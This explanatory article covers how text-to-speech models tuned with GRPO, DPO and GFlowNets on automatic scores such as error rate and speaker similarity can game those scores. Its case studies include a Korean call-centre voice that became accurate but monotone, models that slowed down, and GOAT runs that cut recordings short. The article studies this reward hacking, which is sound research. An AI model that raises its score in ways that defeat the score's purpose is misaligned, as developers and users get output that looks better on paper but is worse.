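# Metric gaming in speech synthesis: how models trained on automatic scores become monotone, repetitive or wordless

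## How speech models are scored and trained on their scores

Text-to-speech (TTS) systems, used in navigation, audiobooks, telephone lines and chatbots, produce spoken audio from written text. Current systems learn from very large collections of recorded speech. Many developers then tune them further by having software score the model's speech and training the model to make high-scoring output more likely. They use automatic scores because hiring people to judge every clip during training is impractical, but these scores measure only some aspects of speech quality. Several teams have reported that speech got worse as a score improved. A Korean call-centre voice made fewer errors but became monotone, while other models slowed down, stopped partway through or filled their output with clicks. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing what these models output, what the scores take as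 input, and how a score is used to change the model.

### From text to tokens to sound

Many current TTS models are language models whose vocabulary includes sounds. A separate program, the codec, cuts speech into short frames and replaces each frame with one or more codes, called speech tokens, from a fixed list. The TTS model takes text, usually with a few seconds of a reference recording of the voice it should copy, and predicts speech tokens frame by frame. A decoder then turns the tokens into a waveform.

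The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, which was trained on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages. One of its two codecs represents speech as 12.5 frames a second, with 16 codes in each 80-millisecond frame. The first code mostly carries the content of the speech, and the other 15 add acoustic detail, including prosody. The main network predicts the first code, and a smaller module predicts the rest before the model moves on to the next frame. Four seconds of speech therefore take 50 frames, or 800 codes. XCodec2, the codec used by the model in the *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026), is simpler, with 50 tokens a second from a single list of 65,536, so the same four seconds take 200 tokens.

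The model normally draws each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same text gives a somewhat different recording on every run. The recording ends when the model stops emitting frames, and the choice of tokens also determines the pitch, pace and pauses. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) keep the decoder frozen while they train their model, Audio8-TTS. If a voice becomes monotone during this kind of training, the change comes from the tokens the model chooses.

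Prosody is the pitch movement, rhythm, stress and pausing of speech. Listeners hear fundamental frequency, or F0, as pitch, and its spread over an utterance shows how monotone a voice is. A reading can be too fast even when its pitch is fine, so *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of automatic TTS evaluators, treats speech rate separately from intonation, which it defines as the pitch contour over phrases and sentences.

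One written sentence has many good readings. Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing What to Stress*, give the example "The manager booked the flight". A speaker correcting a mistake about who did the booking stresses "manager"; a speaker clarifying what the manager booked stresses "flight". Their benchmark pairs 113 such sentences with two contexts each. The best TTS systems, with the context supplied, stressed the right word on both sides in only 3.5% of pairs, while a text-only language model that merely had to name the word managed 76.1%. (An automatic detector judged the stress, and it agreed with listeners about as modestly as the listeners agreed with each other.)

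This makes prosody hard to score, because there is no single correct contour to compare with. All good readings have the right words, the right voice and a clean signal. These are much easier to check, and they are roughly what the usual scores measure.

### The scores

Character error rate (CER) and word error rate (WER) compare the intended text with a speech recogniser's transcript of the generated audio. Each is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the intended text into the transcript, divided by the length of the intended text.

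If the text is "the train leaves at ten" and the recogniser returns "the rain leaves at tin", one letter is missing and another has changed. That is two edits to a text of 19 letters, not counting spaces, so the character error rate (CER) is 2/19, or about 10.5%. Two of the five words are wrong, so the word error rate (WER) is 40%. Both rates can exceed 100%. If the model speaks the sentence correctly but then keeps going, and the recogniser transcribes 25 extra letters, CER is 25/19, or about 132%. A bored reading and an animated one get the same CER if their transcripts match.

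Training requires a score that rises as speech improves, so developers subtract the error rate, or a fraction of it, from 1. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) uses 1 − CER for Chinese and 1 − WER for English. Cai and colleagues use 1 − WER/2 with a minimum of zero, so a WER of 200% or more scores zero.

Speaker similarity compares a generated recording with a reference recording. A speaker encoder, typically a network trained to tell voices apart, converts each recording into a list of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. Researchers disagree about how much prosody those numbers contain. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*, write that speech encoders such as WavLM capture intonation, pitch and pauses.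 Cai and colleagues hold that similarity leaves much of an utterance's expressiveness unconstrained. These claims can both be right. An encoder may well pick up traces of pitch, but the score rewards closeness to the reference, and a flat reference is a poor guide to how an angry or joyful sentence should sound.

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of listeners' quality ratings, usually from 1 to 5. A predicted MOS comes from a model trained to estimate such ratings. The model receives only the generated audio, without the text or a reference voice. Two common predictors are UTMOS and DNSMOS. *FlowTTS-GRPO* uses a version of DNSMOS that scores the speech, background noise and overall quality separately, and it uses the overall score as the reward. These predictors can rank degraded recordings, but they were trained on narrow sets of audio and are risky training targets.

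An emotion classifier also takes only audio. It assigns a probability to each of several labels, such as "happy", "angry" or "neutral", and a developer can use the probability of the requested emotion as a reward. Developers can also use the classifier's output to filter data. *SwanVoice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the classifier emotion2vec+ over its training data and put the clips that were confidently labelled non-neutral into an expressive subset.

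### How a score changes the model

The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. If a trained model produces that number, as with a predicted MOS, that model is called a reward model.

The most common recipe in the recent papers is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on language models for mathematics, and speech teams took it over with few changes. For one text and one reference voice, the model generates a group of candidate recordings. DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question; Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, use four recordings by default in a closely related method. The scoring software gives every candidate a reward, and the trainer converts each reward into an advantage:

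advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update then raises the probability of tokens in candidates with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in candidates with a negative one. In the basic version, all tokens in a candidate share the same advantage. A clipping rule limits how much changing any token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update. The model then generates new candidates and the cycle repeats.

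Four recordings with rewards of 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70 have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.07, so their advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases. In speech it probably matters most late in training, when nearly every candidate has the right words. The remaining differences in reward are tiny and may owe as much to the recogniser as to the speech, but they still affect training as strongly as large ones. Cai and colleagues, who combine two scores, set a minimum on the standard deviation of each to avoid amplifying small variations.

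*M5-TTS* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that if all candidates earn the same reward, the advantage is zero and that reward contributes nothing to the update. Training therefore treats a lively recording and a flat one the same if their rewards are equal. If the flat one is transcribed slightly more accurately, the update favours all of its tokens, including the ones that made it flat.

M5-TTS reduces this problem by applying corrections close to the errors. It counts recogniser edits for each character, compares the counts across the group, and applies the result to the frames in which that character sounds. Earlier characters in the same clause receive a fading share of any penalty. Speaker similarity still applies to the whole recording, as does a pause reward, which checks that the gaps between characters stay within set durations. M5-TTS is therefore one of the systems with at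 least one timing term in its reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the sampling and scoring during training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from a fixed set of pairs, each with one output marked as better. For each output, let the gain be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. The loss for a pair is then

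loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the better output − gain of the worse output))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the starting model holds the new one back. Lowering the loss makes the better output more probable relative to the worse one, and pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round count most. A lot hangs on who does the marking. The Qwen Team built its pairs from human feedback. Hu and colleagues proposed recordings from Google's Gemini TTS as the better ones and their own model's as the worse, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each pair; its preferences matched those of human listeners in 80.1% of the pairs they evaluated. Where an automatic score picks the winner, DPO trains on that score just as GRPO does.

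The third ingredient is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which is based on a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The trainer maximises the reward minus β times the divergence between the current model and a frozen reference, usually the model before tuning. *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* (2026) follows this pattern, and M5-TTS sets β to 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, preserves variety, and prevents a collapse onto single high-scoring answers. But it penalises a drift towards flat pitch as much as an equally large drift towards correct pronunciation, so it can slow the damage but not single it out. In the iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath*, the trainer also resets the reference to the current model between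 rounds, which lets small drifts add up.

### A typical reward in full

SwanVoice, a model from ByteDance and Zhejiang University published in May 2026, generates speech for one to four speakers. Its reward has two terms. For the first, a recogniser turns the audio into phones, the individual speech sounds, and the trainer computes WER on phones instead of words. The phone term is exp(−WER), which equals 1 for a perfect reading and falls towards 0 as errors pile up. The second term is the speaker similarity between the output and the reference. The reward is their average:

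reward = ½ × (exp(−WER) + similarity)

If a reading has two errors in 40 phones, its WER is 0.05 and its phone term is about 0.95. With a similarity of 0.80, the reward is about 0.88. When a reading is nearly perfect, a change of one percentage point in phone error affects the reward as much as a change of 0.01 in similarity.

Neither term measures the pitch range, pace or variety of a sentence. In Chinese, the recogniser labels each phone with its tone, and tones are pitch patterns, so the rewards do penalise wrong tones, but not the melody of the sentence as a whole. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards do not target expressiveness.

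The SwanVoice paper also reports, from informal listening, that the tuned model sounded more expressive than before, and treats this as a side effect. So training on a reward that leaves out prosody does not have to flatten it. SwanVoice differs from the systems above in two ways that may matter. It generates continuous values instead of discrete tokens, and its training method, DiffusionNFT, subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

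The combination of WER and similarity is common in TTS tuning, according to Gu and colleagues. The first reinforcement stage of Audio8-TTS also uses it, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. That stage cut the mean error rate on nine languages from 5.41% to 5.01%, but listeners in a blind comparison rated the model about the same as the version before it.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows a larger gap. Their full reward combines WER, similarity and UTMOS with a judgement of prosody by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they trained without the prosody judgement, the model scored 62.9 on an emotion benchmark, compared with 92.3 under the full reward. WER was almost the same (1.52% against 1.51%), while similarity (0.66 against 0.62) and UTMOS (3.42 against 3.32) were higher. The emotion score is also automatic, so its exact value should be treated with caution. Still, a developer who looked only at WER,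 similarity and UTMOS would have picked the less expressive model.

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve its purpose. The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying idea in a 1975 article on British monetary policy, where he remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is a little too strong for speech, because CER can still measure word accuracy reasonably well after a model has trained on it, but a low CER becomes weaker evidence that the speech is good.

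Speech can also get worse because nothing in the reward constrains some quality, which then drifts. The model has found a shortcut only when the damage itself earns reward. Cai and colleagues describe how a shortcut could arise in the last stage of their training, which adds a learned critic that scores realism. They had trained the critic to give lower scores to speech with shortened pauses, so longer recordings might score higher whether or not their pace was natural, and WER and similarity would barely change. To guard against this risk, they added a penalty for recordings more than 35% longer than the human reference. They don't say that any training run had already taken the shortcut.

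## A call-centre voice that became accurate and monotone

*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes how Channel Corporation, a company in Seoul, tried to build a natural-sounding Korean voice for customer-service calls. The team started with Llasa-1B, a TTS model based on the language model LLaMA, and it outputs XCodec2 tokens. They trained it on about 36,000 hours of public Korean recordings, then on 18 hours of one woman handling customer calls to make the voice conversational. This model, channel-base, made few errors and did well with listeners. The team then tuned it with GRPO on 1.6 million texts, which made it more accurate, but listeners liked it far less.

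### The reward

The reward combines two terms. One falls as the character error rate rises:

accuracy term = 1 − tanh(a × CER)

The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the term is 1 for a perfect transcript and close to 0 for a hopeless one. The other term uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is low when a model assigns the right tokens a high probability:

likelihood term = exp(−NLL / b)

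The constants a and b set how quickly each term falls. In the company's public repository for this kind of training, channel-io's *ch-tts-llasa-rl-grpo*, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper produces both the transcript and the likelihood used for NLL. Both terms therefore depend on how easily one recogniser can recover the text from the audio. The paper defines NLL as an average "per generated token", which could also mean the TTS model's own speech tokens.

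The reward is their weighted harmonic mean:

reward = 1 / (0.6 / accuracy term + 0.4 / likelihood term)

A harmonic mean stays low if either term is low. With *a* set to 3, a recording with a CER of 100% has an accuracy term of about 0.005. Even if its likelihood term were 0.95, the harmonic mean would be 0.008, compared with 0.38 for an ordinary weighted average.

Suppose the model reads a 25-character sentence twice. One reading is lively, Whisper gets one character wrong (a CER of 4%), and the NLL is 0.30. The other is even and careful, Whisper gets everything right, and the NLL is 0.15. Shin and colleagues tuned a and b on held-out data; with both at 3, the rewards are:

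| Reading | Accuracy term | Likelihood term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 0.881 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
| Even | 1.000 | 0.951 | 0.980 |

GRPO would reinforce the even reading. A perfect Whisper transcription would raise the lively reading's reward only to 0.960, still below the even reading's 0.980. The example assumes that even speech is easier for Whisper to transcribe. Shin and colleagues did not test this directly, but it would explain why their voice became monotone.

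### Fewer errors, fewer votes

To test the voices, the team compiled KoCC-TTS, a set of 50 sentences from real Korean call-centre conversations. They calculated CER from Whisper's transcripts of the output. In a blind listening test, 27 people cast 596 votes, each a choice between two recordings. The team converted the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, where a player's rating depends on who they beat and lose to.

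| Voice | CER | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| channel-base after DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190.1 |
| channel-base | 2.90% | 1150.1 |
| channel-base after DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1096.5 |
| channel-base after DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064.2 |
| Supertone | 2.98% | 1046.9 |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 4.74% | 955.1 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity | 42.63% | 878.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 2.91% | 848.9 |
| GRPO | 2.20% | 753.7 |

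The GRPO voice made the fewest errors but came last with listeners, 396 Elo points behind channel-base. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means listeners would prefer channel-base about 91% of the time.

In exchange, GRPO cut CER from 2.90% to 2.20%. If the 50 sentences average 40 characters, that means 44 wrong characters out of 2,000 instead of 58. Some of those errors will be Whisper's rather than the voice's. Training used the same recogniser, so part of the gain may come from speech that suits Whisper in particular. The drop is probably not due to chance in a small test set, since channel-io reports a similar drop on an internal set, from 2.66% to 2.04%. The repository describes this as "enhanced synthesis quality", a conclusion anyone would draw from those two numbers alone, and gives no listening results.

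The evidence on pitch is less precise than the votes. Shin and colleagues plot the distribution of log F0 before and after GRPO and report that pitch varies less afterwards. But according to the plot's title, the values are "per-utterance z-normalized", meaning that the team subtracted each recording's average and divided by its standard deviation. Every recording then has the same spread, so a voice whose pitch range had simply halved would produce the same curve. A narrower curve can still show that the pitch stays near its average most of the time and occasionally jumps, which fits a monotone delivery, but it can't show how much of the range disappeared.

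A second team saw the same flattening in a different kind of speech, so it isn't peculiar to Korean, to Llasa or to one company's data. In *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to speak lines from Chinese dramas in character. When they applied GRPO with CER as the only reward, the error rate fell from 3.33% to 0.78%, the lowest of any version they tested. But trained annotators' average score for how well the delivery fitted the scene and the character also fell, from 3.18 to 2.33 out of 5. Ren and colleagues describe the speech as flatter and less expressive. When they added a style term to the reward, the score rose to 3.58 and the error rate was still only 1.13%.

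In the Korean test, CER also predicted listeners' preferences poorly among the other voices. GPT-4o-mini-tts and channel-base had nearly the same CER but were 301 Elo points apart. Channel-base had an advantage because its training included calls of the kind the test sentences came from, while the commercial services ran on their default settings. Once nearly all the words are right, a slightly lower CER seems to make little difference to listeners, and other qualities of the voice matter more.

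Preference votes don't always show that a voice is unusable, either. The GRPO voice trained with speaker similarity has a CER of 42.63% and often fails to stop talking, yet it scored 125 points higher in the votes than the GRPO voice with a CER of 2.20%. A company choosing a voice therefore has reason to ask for both a low CER and a high preference score.

### Adding speaker similarity

That voice came from an attempt to fix the monotony. Shin and colleagues added similarity to the target speaker as a third term in the harmonic mean and changed the weights to 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for likelihood and 0.2 for similarity. They presumably hoped that a voice closer to the real agent's would also take on more of her intonation.

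Similarity rose, but training became unstable. The model spoke the text but often failed to produce the token that ends a recording, so the audio ran on and CER rose sharply.

Shin and colleagues suggest that the model had partially "hacked" the objective, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula. Accuracy still had half the weight, and the harmonic mean drops sharply when accuracy is poor, so a recording with a CER of 100% would earn a reward of about 0.01, however close the voice was to the target. Unless the scoring software overlooked the extra audio, running on should have lowered the reward by far more than similarity could raise it. Instability seems more likely, though similarity rewards do not always cause it. The error rate of Audio8-TTS fell when its developers trained it on word errors and similarity together.

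### Two hundred human choices per round

Shin and colleagues concluded that the reward, not GRPO, caused the problem, and that no automatic prosody score was good enough to replace that reward, so they used human judgements instead. In each round, the current model generates pairs of recordings, human labellers pick the better recording in each of 200 pairs, and DPO trains the model on those choices. The updated model generates new pairs for the next round and becomes the reference for the next DPO update, so drift can add up from round to round.

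The DPO rounds apparently started from channel-base, which had an Elo of 1150.1 and an error rate of 2.90%. In round one, Elo fell by about 54 points to 1096.5 and the error rate doubled to 5.80%. The paper says that Elo "rises to 1096.5" in this round, which is true only in comparison with the GRPO voice. Elo reached 1190.1 in round two, the only result above channel-base, and fell to 1064.2 in round three. The error rate fell to 3.60% and then 3.30%, but stayed above channel-base's.

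Round two's 40-point lead, which corresponds to winning about 56% of direct comparisons, is too small to show that DPO improved on channel-base. If the 596 votes were spread evenly over the nine voices, each voice took part in about 132 of them, and the standard error of a gap between two closely matched voices would be about 40 points, as large as the lead itself. The real uncertainty is greater, because the votes came from only 27 people and 50 sentences. All three DPO voices did beat the GRPO voice, by 310 to 436 points, which is far too much to put down to chance.

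The experiment also does not show that DPO can repair a flattened voice. Shin and colleagues write that it "restores" prosodic variation, but they seem to have applied it to channel-base, which had not lost any. To test repair, they would need to start from the GRPO voice. The result is still useful because training on 600 human choices over three rounds changed the voice without making it monotone, whereas training on 1.6 million texts scored by a recogniser flattened it.

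### A similar reward with the opposite result

In the same month, September 2025, Liu, Hu and colleagues published *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*. They used a reward of the same form, with the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and reported that speech became more natural. They tuned two models, Llasa-1B and Alibaba's CosyVoice 2. CosyVoice 2's error rates fell in all four languages tested, with Korean falling from 8.58% to 6.16%. Native speakers also rated the tuned model higher in all four languages, and its mean opinion score in English rose from 4.22 to 4.43.

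| | Shin and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the listening test | Llasa-1B, adapted to one Korean speaker | CosyVoice 2, copying reference voices |
| Texts used for GRPO | 1.6 million | 4,000 |
| KL penalty (β) | None reported | 0.1 |
| Listeners | 27 in total | 10 per language |
| Task | Choose between two recordings | Rate overall naturalness from 1 to 5 |

The different definitions of likelihood probably explain little. Liu and colleagues feed the correct text through Whisper's decoder and sum the negative log-probabilities of its tokens, while Shin and colleagues average them. All candidates in a GRPO group share the same text, so within a group the two versions differ only in scale.

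Their analysis shows that in most of their recordings the accuracy term was already at its maximum, and only the likelihood term still distinguished candidates. Liu and colleagues introduced the likelihood term partly because CER is insensitive to prosody and fluency. The Korean result suggests that relying on a recogniser's confidence does not protect prosody either.

The results for Llasa-1B, the model that Shin and colleagues also started from, are more telling. GRPO cut its Chinese error rate from 7.73% to 1.30%, a much larger improvement than for CosyVoice 2, yet listeners heard no significant gain in naturalness. Liu and colleagues left the reasons to future work. Removing that many errors should have pleased listeners, so perhaps something else about the speech got worse and cancelled the benefit, but without published ratings that remains a guess.

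In Llasa, a single stream of tokens determines everything the decoder turns into sound, including pitch. *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with two stages. A language model chooses 25 tokens a second that mainly carry content, and a separate network adds acoustic detail using the reference recording. Liu and colleagues trained only the language model, so the unchanged second stage may have preserved some of the liveliness.

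That can't be the whole explanation, because CosyVoice 2's language model also handles prosody. Du and colleagues give it the reference recording's tokens so that it can imitate accent, emotion and style. According to the review *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025), tokens from this family of tokenizers also preserve prosody better than those of comparable content-based systems. GRPO could therefore have flattened CosyVoice 2's prosody as well.

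The amount of training is at least as plausible a cause. Shin and colleagues used 400 times as many texts, and their voice already made few errors. Liu and colleagues also used a KL penalty, which would have kept their model closer to its starting point. Ren and colleagues, whose CER-only model became monotone, set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001, a hundredth of the value Liu and colleagues used.

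These studies differ in too many ways to isolate the penalty's effect, but *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards* directly compares training with and without it. Without the penalty, a reward based on errors in the phonetic kana script more than doubled the average output length within a few thousand steps. With β at 0.04, length stayed close to normal. An ordinary CER reward changed length only moderately, even without the penalty. The experiment concerns length, not pitch, but it shows that this one setting can determine whether a reward is harmless or destructive.

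The listening tests may also have measured different things. Listeners can rate a voice as more natural overall because it no longer mispronounces words, even if its intonation is a little duller. They may notice the dullness when they compare it directly with a livelier voice.

Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, found that the ranking of six commercial systems depended on the question listeners were asked. They collected 13,649 judgments by playing American listeners the same pairs of synthetic agents and asking half of them which sounded more like a real person and the other half which they would prefer to talk to. Rime's system had a 68% chance of beating an average competitor on the first question and 49% on the second. More varied pitch improved an agent's chances only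 when listeners were choosing whom to talk to. That is arguably the question that matters for a call-centre voice, but Liu and colleagues asked about overall naturalness.

Later work has tended to present only one side of this disagreement. In *EmphTTS*, Li, Rech and colleagues (2026) credit Liu and colleagues with better intelligibility but leave out the higher naturalness ratings, and they cite the Korean study as showing that rewards based on transcription make speech monotone. That claim is too general. Such a reward flattened the Korean voice and the drama model, but listeners thought CosyVoice 2 sounded better after a short, tightly restrained training run.

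## Speech that slows down, breaks off or pauses wrongly

A transcript records the words but not their timing. If a model takes six seconds to say a sentence that should take four, and the recogniser still gets every word right, the error rate is zero. A reward based on transcripts therefore does not control how long the speech lasts, and slow speech may even score higher because it is easier to transcribe.

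Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, note that TTS models tend to slow down during reinforcement learning for this reason. The team, from Alibaba, attributes the observation to earlier work and gives no measurements of its own. *Seed-TTS* (2024), a report on ByteDance's speech models, gives a first-hand account. When its developers trained on WER and speaker similarity, they saw the model drift towards "slower and more clearly pronounced utterances" that sounded less natural. They don't give speaking rates either, and listeners preferred the version they settled on to the untuned model in 44.1% of comparisons and the untuned model in 30.9%. Du and colleagues noticed the same link between pace and recognition in a comparison that didn't involve a reward. Their base model spoke more slowly than a version adapted to one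 fast speaker, and they thought the slower speech was easier for recognisers.

The best measurements of a slowdown come from a model with a mixed reward. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a Cantonese voice that speaks to older people the way healthcare professionals do. Half of the reward came from a recogniser and half from an "expert" reward model, which had learned to prefer the professionals' recordings to neutral speech. Eight people aged 66 to 83 rated the results from 1 to 5.

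| Voice | Average length | Silence | Syllable errors | F0 spread relative to the professionals | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 19.27 s | 5.43 s | 13.79% | 1.00 | 3.45 |
| Model before GRPO | 19.62 s | 5.42 s | 9.93% | 1.02 | 3.55 |
| Model after GRPO | 27.62 s | 11.51 s | 11.58% | 1.18 | 2.70 |

GRPO added eight seconds to the average recording, about six of them silence. Han and colleagues think the model had exaggerated the professionals' slow delivery. The recogniser's part of the reward can't have been the main cause, since errors went up, but it did little to prevent the damage. It was 1 − tanh(3 × syllable error rate), which falls only from 0.71 to 0.67 at these average rates. When the team kept retraining the expert reward model on the TTS model's latest output, the average length returned to 19.62 seconds.

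### A reward for normal length and a reward for variety

Gao and colleagues tuned CosyVoice 2 and added two terms to the recognition reward. One penalises a recording whose length differs from the median of its group:

duration reward = −|length − group median| / group median

The other is meant to keep the speech expressive. It adds up the token edits needed to turn a recording into each of the others in its group, then adds the spread of its pitch:

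diversity reward = (sum of edit distances to the others) / (group size × own length) + standard deviation of normalised F0

The paper does not define "normalised". The example below divides F0 by each recording's average. Dividing it by each recording's standard deviation, as in the Korean pitch plot, would make the pitch part useless.

In a hypothetical example, four recordings of one sentence, A, B, C and D, have 80, 95, 105 and 140 tokens, with a median of 100. At CosyVoice 2's 25 tokens a second, they last between 3.2 and 5.6 seconds. The edit distances are 60 between A and B, 68 between A and C, 90 between A and D, 56 between B and C, 94 between B and D, and 96 between C and D. The token part for A is then (60 + 68 + 90) / (4 × 80), or 0.68.

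| Recording | Tokens | Duration reward | Token part | F0 spread | Diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −0.20 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| B | 95 | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| C | 105 | −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| D | 140 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The duration reward correctly penalises D, which is far too slow. But B and C get the same penalty, although C is about 11% longer. If C is a little easier to recognise, its combined reward is higher than B's, and the next group will probably centre on a slightly slower pace. If all four recordings became 20% longer, the median would rise to 120 and every duration reward would stay the same. Comparing each recording with the median can therefore remove outliers without stopping the whole group from slowing down.

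That is an inference from the formula, and Gao and colleagues report that the term did prevent slowing. But they publish no speaking rates, and their KL penalty, with β at 0.1, would also have limited any change in pace. A fixed reference is safer. Cai and colleagues, for example, compare each recording with a human one, whose length does not change during training.

The diversity reward can favor recordings that break off early, because its token part divides the number of edits by the recording's own length. This is why D has the lowest token part even though it needs the most edits to match the others. Suppose a recording breaks off after 20 tokens while the other three have 100. It is at least 80 edits away from each of them, so its token part is at least 240 / (4 × 20), or 3.0. It would lose 0.8 on duration and perhaps another 0.8 on accuracy. With equal weights, it would still beat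 the complete recordings. The paper gives no weights and reports no such failure, so this is only a risk in the formula as printed.

Pitch spread is also easy to raise without making speech livelier. A wobble on every vowel or stress on the wrong word will increase it. The slow Cantonese voice had an F0 spread 18% wider than the professionals' but got the lowest rating in the table. Han's team had not rewarded pitch spread, so the model wasn't exploiting it, but such a reward would have given that voice a higher score than the one listeners preferred.

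The measured effects are small. Gao's team combined GRPO with differentiable reward optimisation (DiffRO), in which a recogniser reads the speech tokens directly and passes corrections back to the TTS model.

| Reward | Chinese WER | English WER |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 4.28% | 6.07% |
| Recognition only | 3.38% | 5.40% |
| Recognition and duration | 3.33% | 5.28% |
| Recognition, duration and diversity | 3.41% | 5.58% |

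Errors fell slightly with the duration penalty, which is surprising if slow speech helps recognisers. Perhaps the penalty mainly removed recordings that ran on. The team found outputs full of repeated tokens that never reached a stop, and it applied DiffRO only to recordings with a positive advantage so that the model would not learn from the bad ones. Without this filter, the combined training deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps, as did GRPO alone.

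Gao and colleagues say that the version with the diversity reward did best in subjective evaluation, but they don't report the scores or the number of listeners. There is therefore no published evidence that the reward achieves its main purpose, more expressive speech.

Alibaba has nevertheless kept the approach. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines rewards for content, duration, diversity and pause timing, and leaves extreme failures, such as repetitions and missing stops, out of the GRPO updates. This steadies training, but presumably also means that the model never gets a penalty for those failures. The system ranked first on Artificial Analysis's public listening leaderboard in July 2026, though its confidence interval overlapped with the runner-up's. The ranking shows that a model trained with a composite reward can produce a voice people like, but because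 it reflects five stages of training, it is weak evidence about the effect of any single reward.

### GOAT: recordings that stop too early

Speech can also become too short even when no recogniser is involved. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to stop CosyVoice 2 from skipping, repeating and garbling words. On 200 difficult sentences, they found that the model made more errors in recordings where it was less certain about its tokens, with a correlation of about 0.64. Their method, GOAT, therefore trains the model to favour token sequences to which it already assigns high probability.

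Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward, which tends to concentrate probability on the best output. GOAT uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method that trains a model to sample each output in proportion to its reward. An output with three times the reward of another should come up three times as often. The reward is

reward = p^(1/T)

where p is the starting model's probability for the whole token sequence and T is a temperature. With T at 1, the reward equals the old probability and there is nothing to learn. With T at 0.825, a sequence that was four times as probable as another should become 5.4 times as probable.

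To get there, training compares the new model with the starting model on every stretch of a recording, from single tokens up to the whole sequence. For each stretch,

loss = (log P − (1/T) × log p)²

where P and p are the probabilities that the new and starting models give to the tokens in that stretch. With T below 1, no model can bring this to zero everywhere, because the required token probabilities add up to less than 1. Training therefore settles on a compromise. The stretches matter a great deal: an otherwise similar version that scored only whole sequences had a CER of 11.72% on difficult Chinese sentences, compared with 6.61%.

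In some runs, the token sequences suddenly became much shorter and the audio broke off early. Liu, Fang and colleagues call this reward hacking but don't derive it from the formula. An invented example shows how the reward could favour short recordings. Suppose a normal recording has 100 tokens, the model chooses among four equally likely tokens at each step, and it stops after 50 tokens once in a million recordings. There are 4^100 possible full-length recordings but only 4^50 possible half-length ones. Even with the one-in-a-million factor, each short recording is therefore far more probable than each long one, and long recordings are more common overall only because there are so many possible ones.

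Raising probabilities to a power above 1 favours whatever is individually most probable. Sampling in proportion to the reward would cut off about 11% of recordings at T = 0.825 and more than 99% at T = 0.725.

To fix this, the team changed the training schedule and kept the reward the same. T falls linearly from 1 to 0.825, so the pressure builds gradually. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises to 0.00001 over 20 steps and then falls along a cosine curve until step 1,500 or 2,500.

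With both measures in place, the English model finished with a WER of 2.16%. With a fixed learning rate, the output length collapsed and the WER was 2.64%. Without the temperature decay, it was 2.75%, but training looked more stable, which is odd for a measure that was supposed to add stability. The learning-rate schedule seems to have done most of the protecting, while the decay helped accuracy. Premature reward hacking returned when the team lowered the final temperature, raised the maximum learning rate to 0.00005 or stretched the schedule to 3,500 steps. The shortcut was still there, then, and the chosen settings simply stopped short of it. (For runs that went wrong, the team scored checkpoints from before the damage, so the error rates do not describe the truncated speech itself.)

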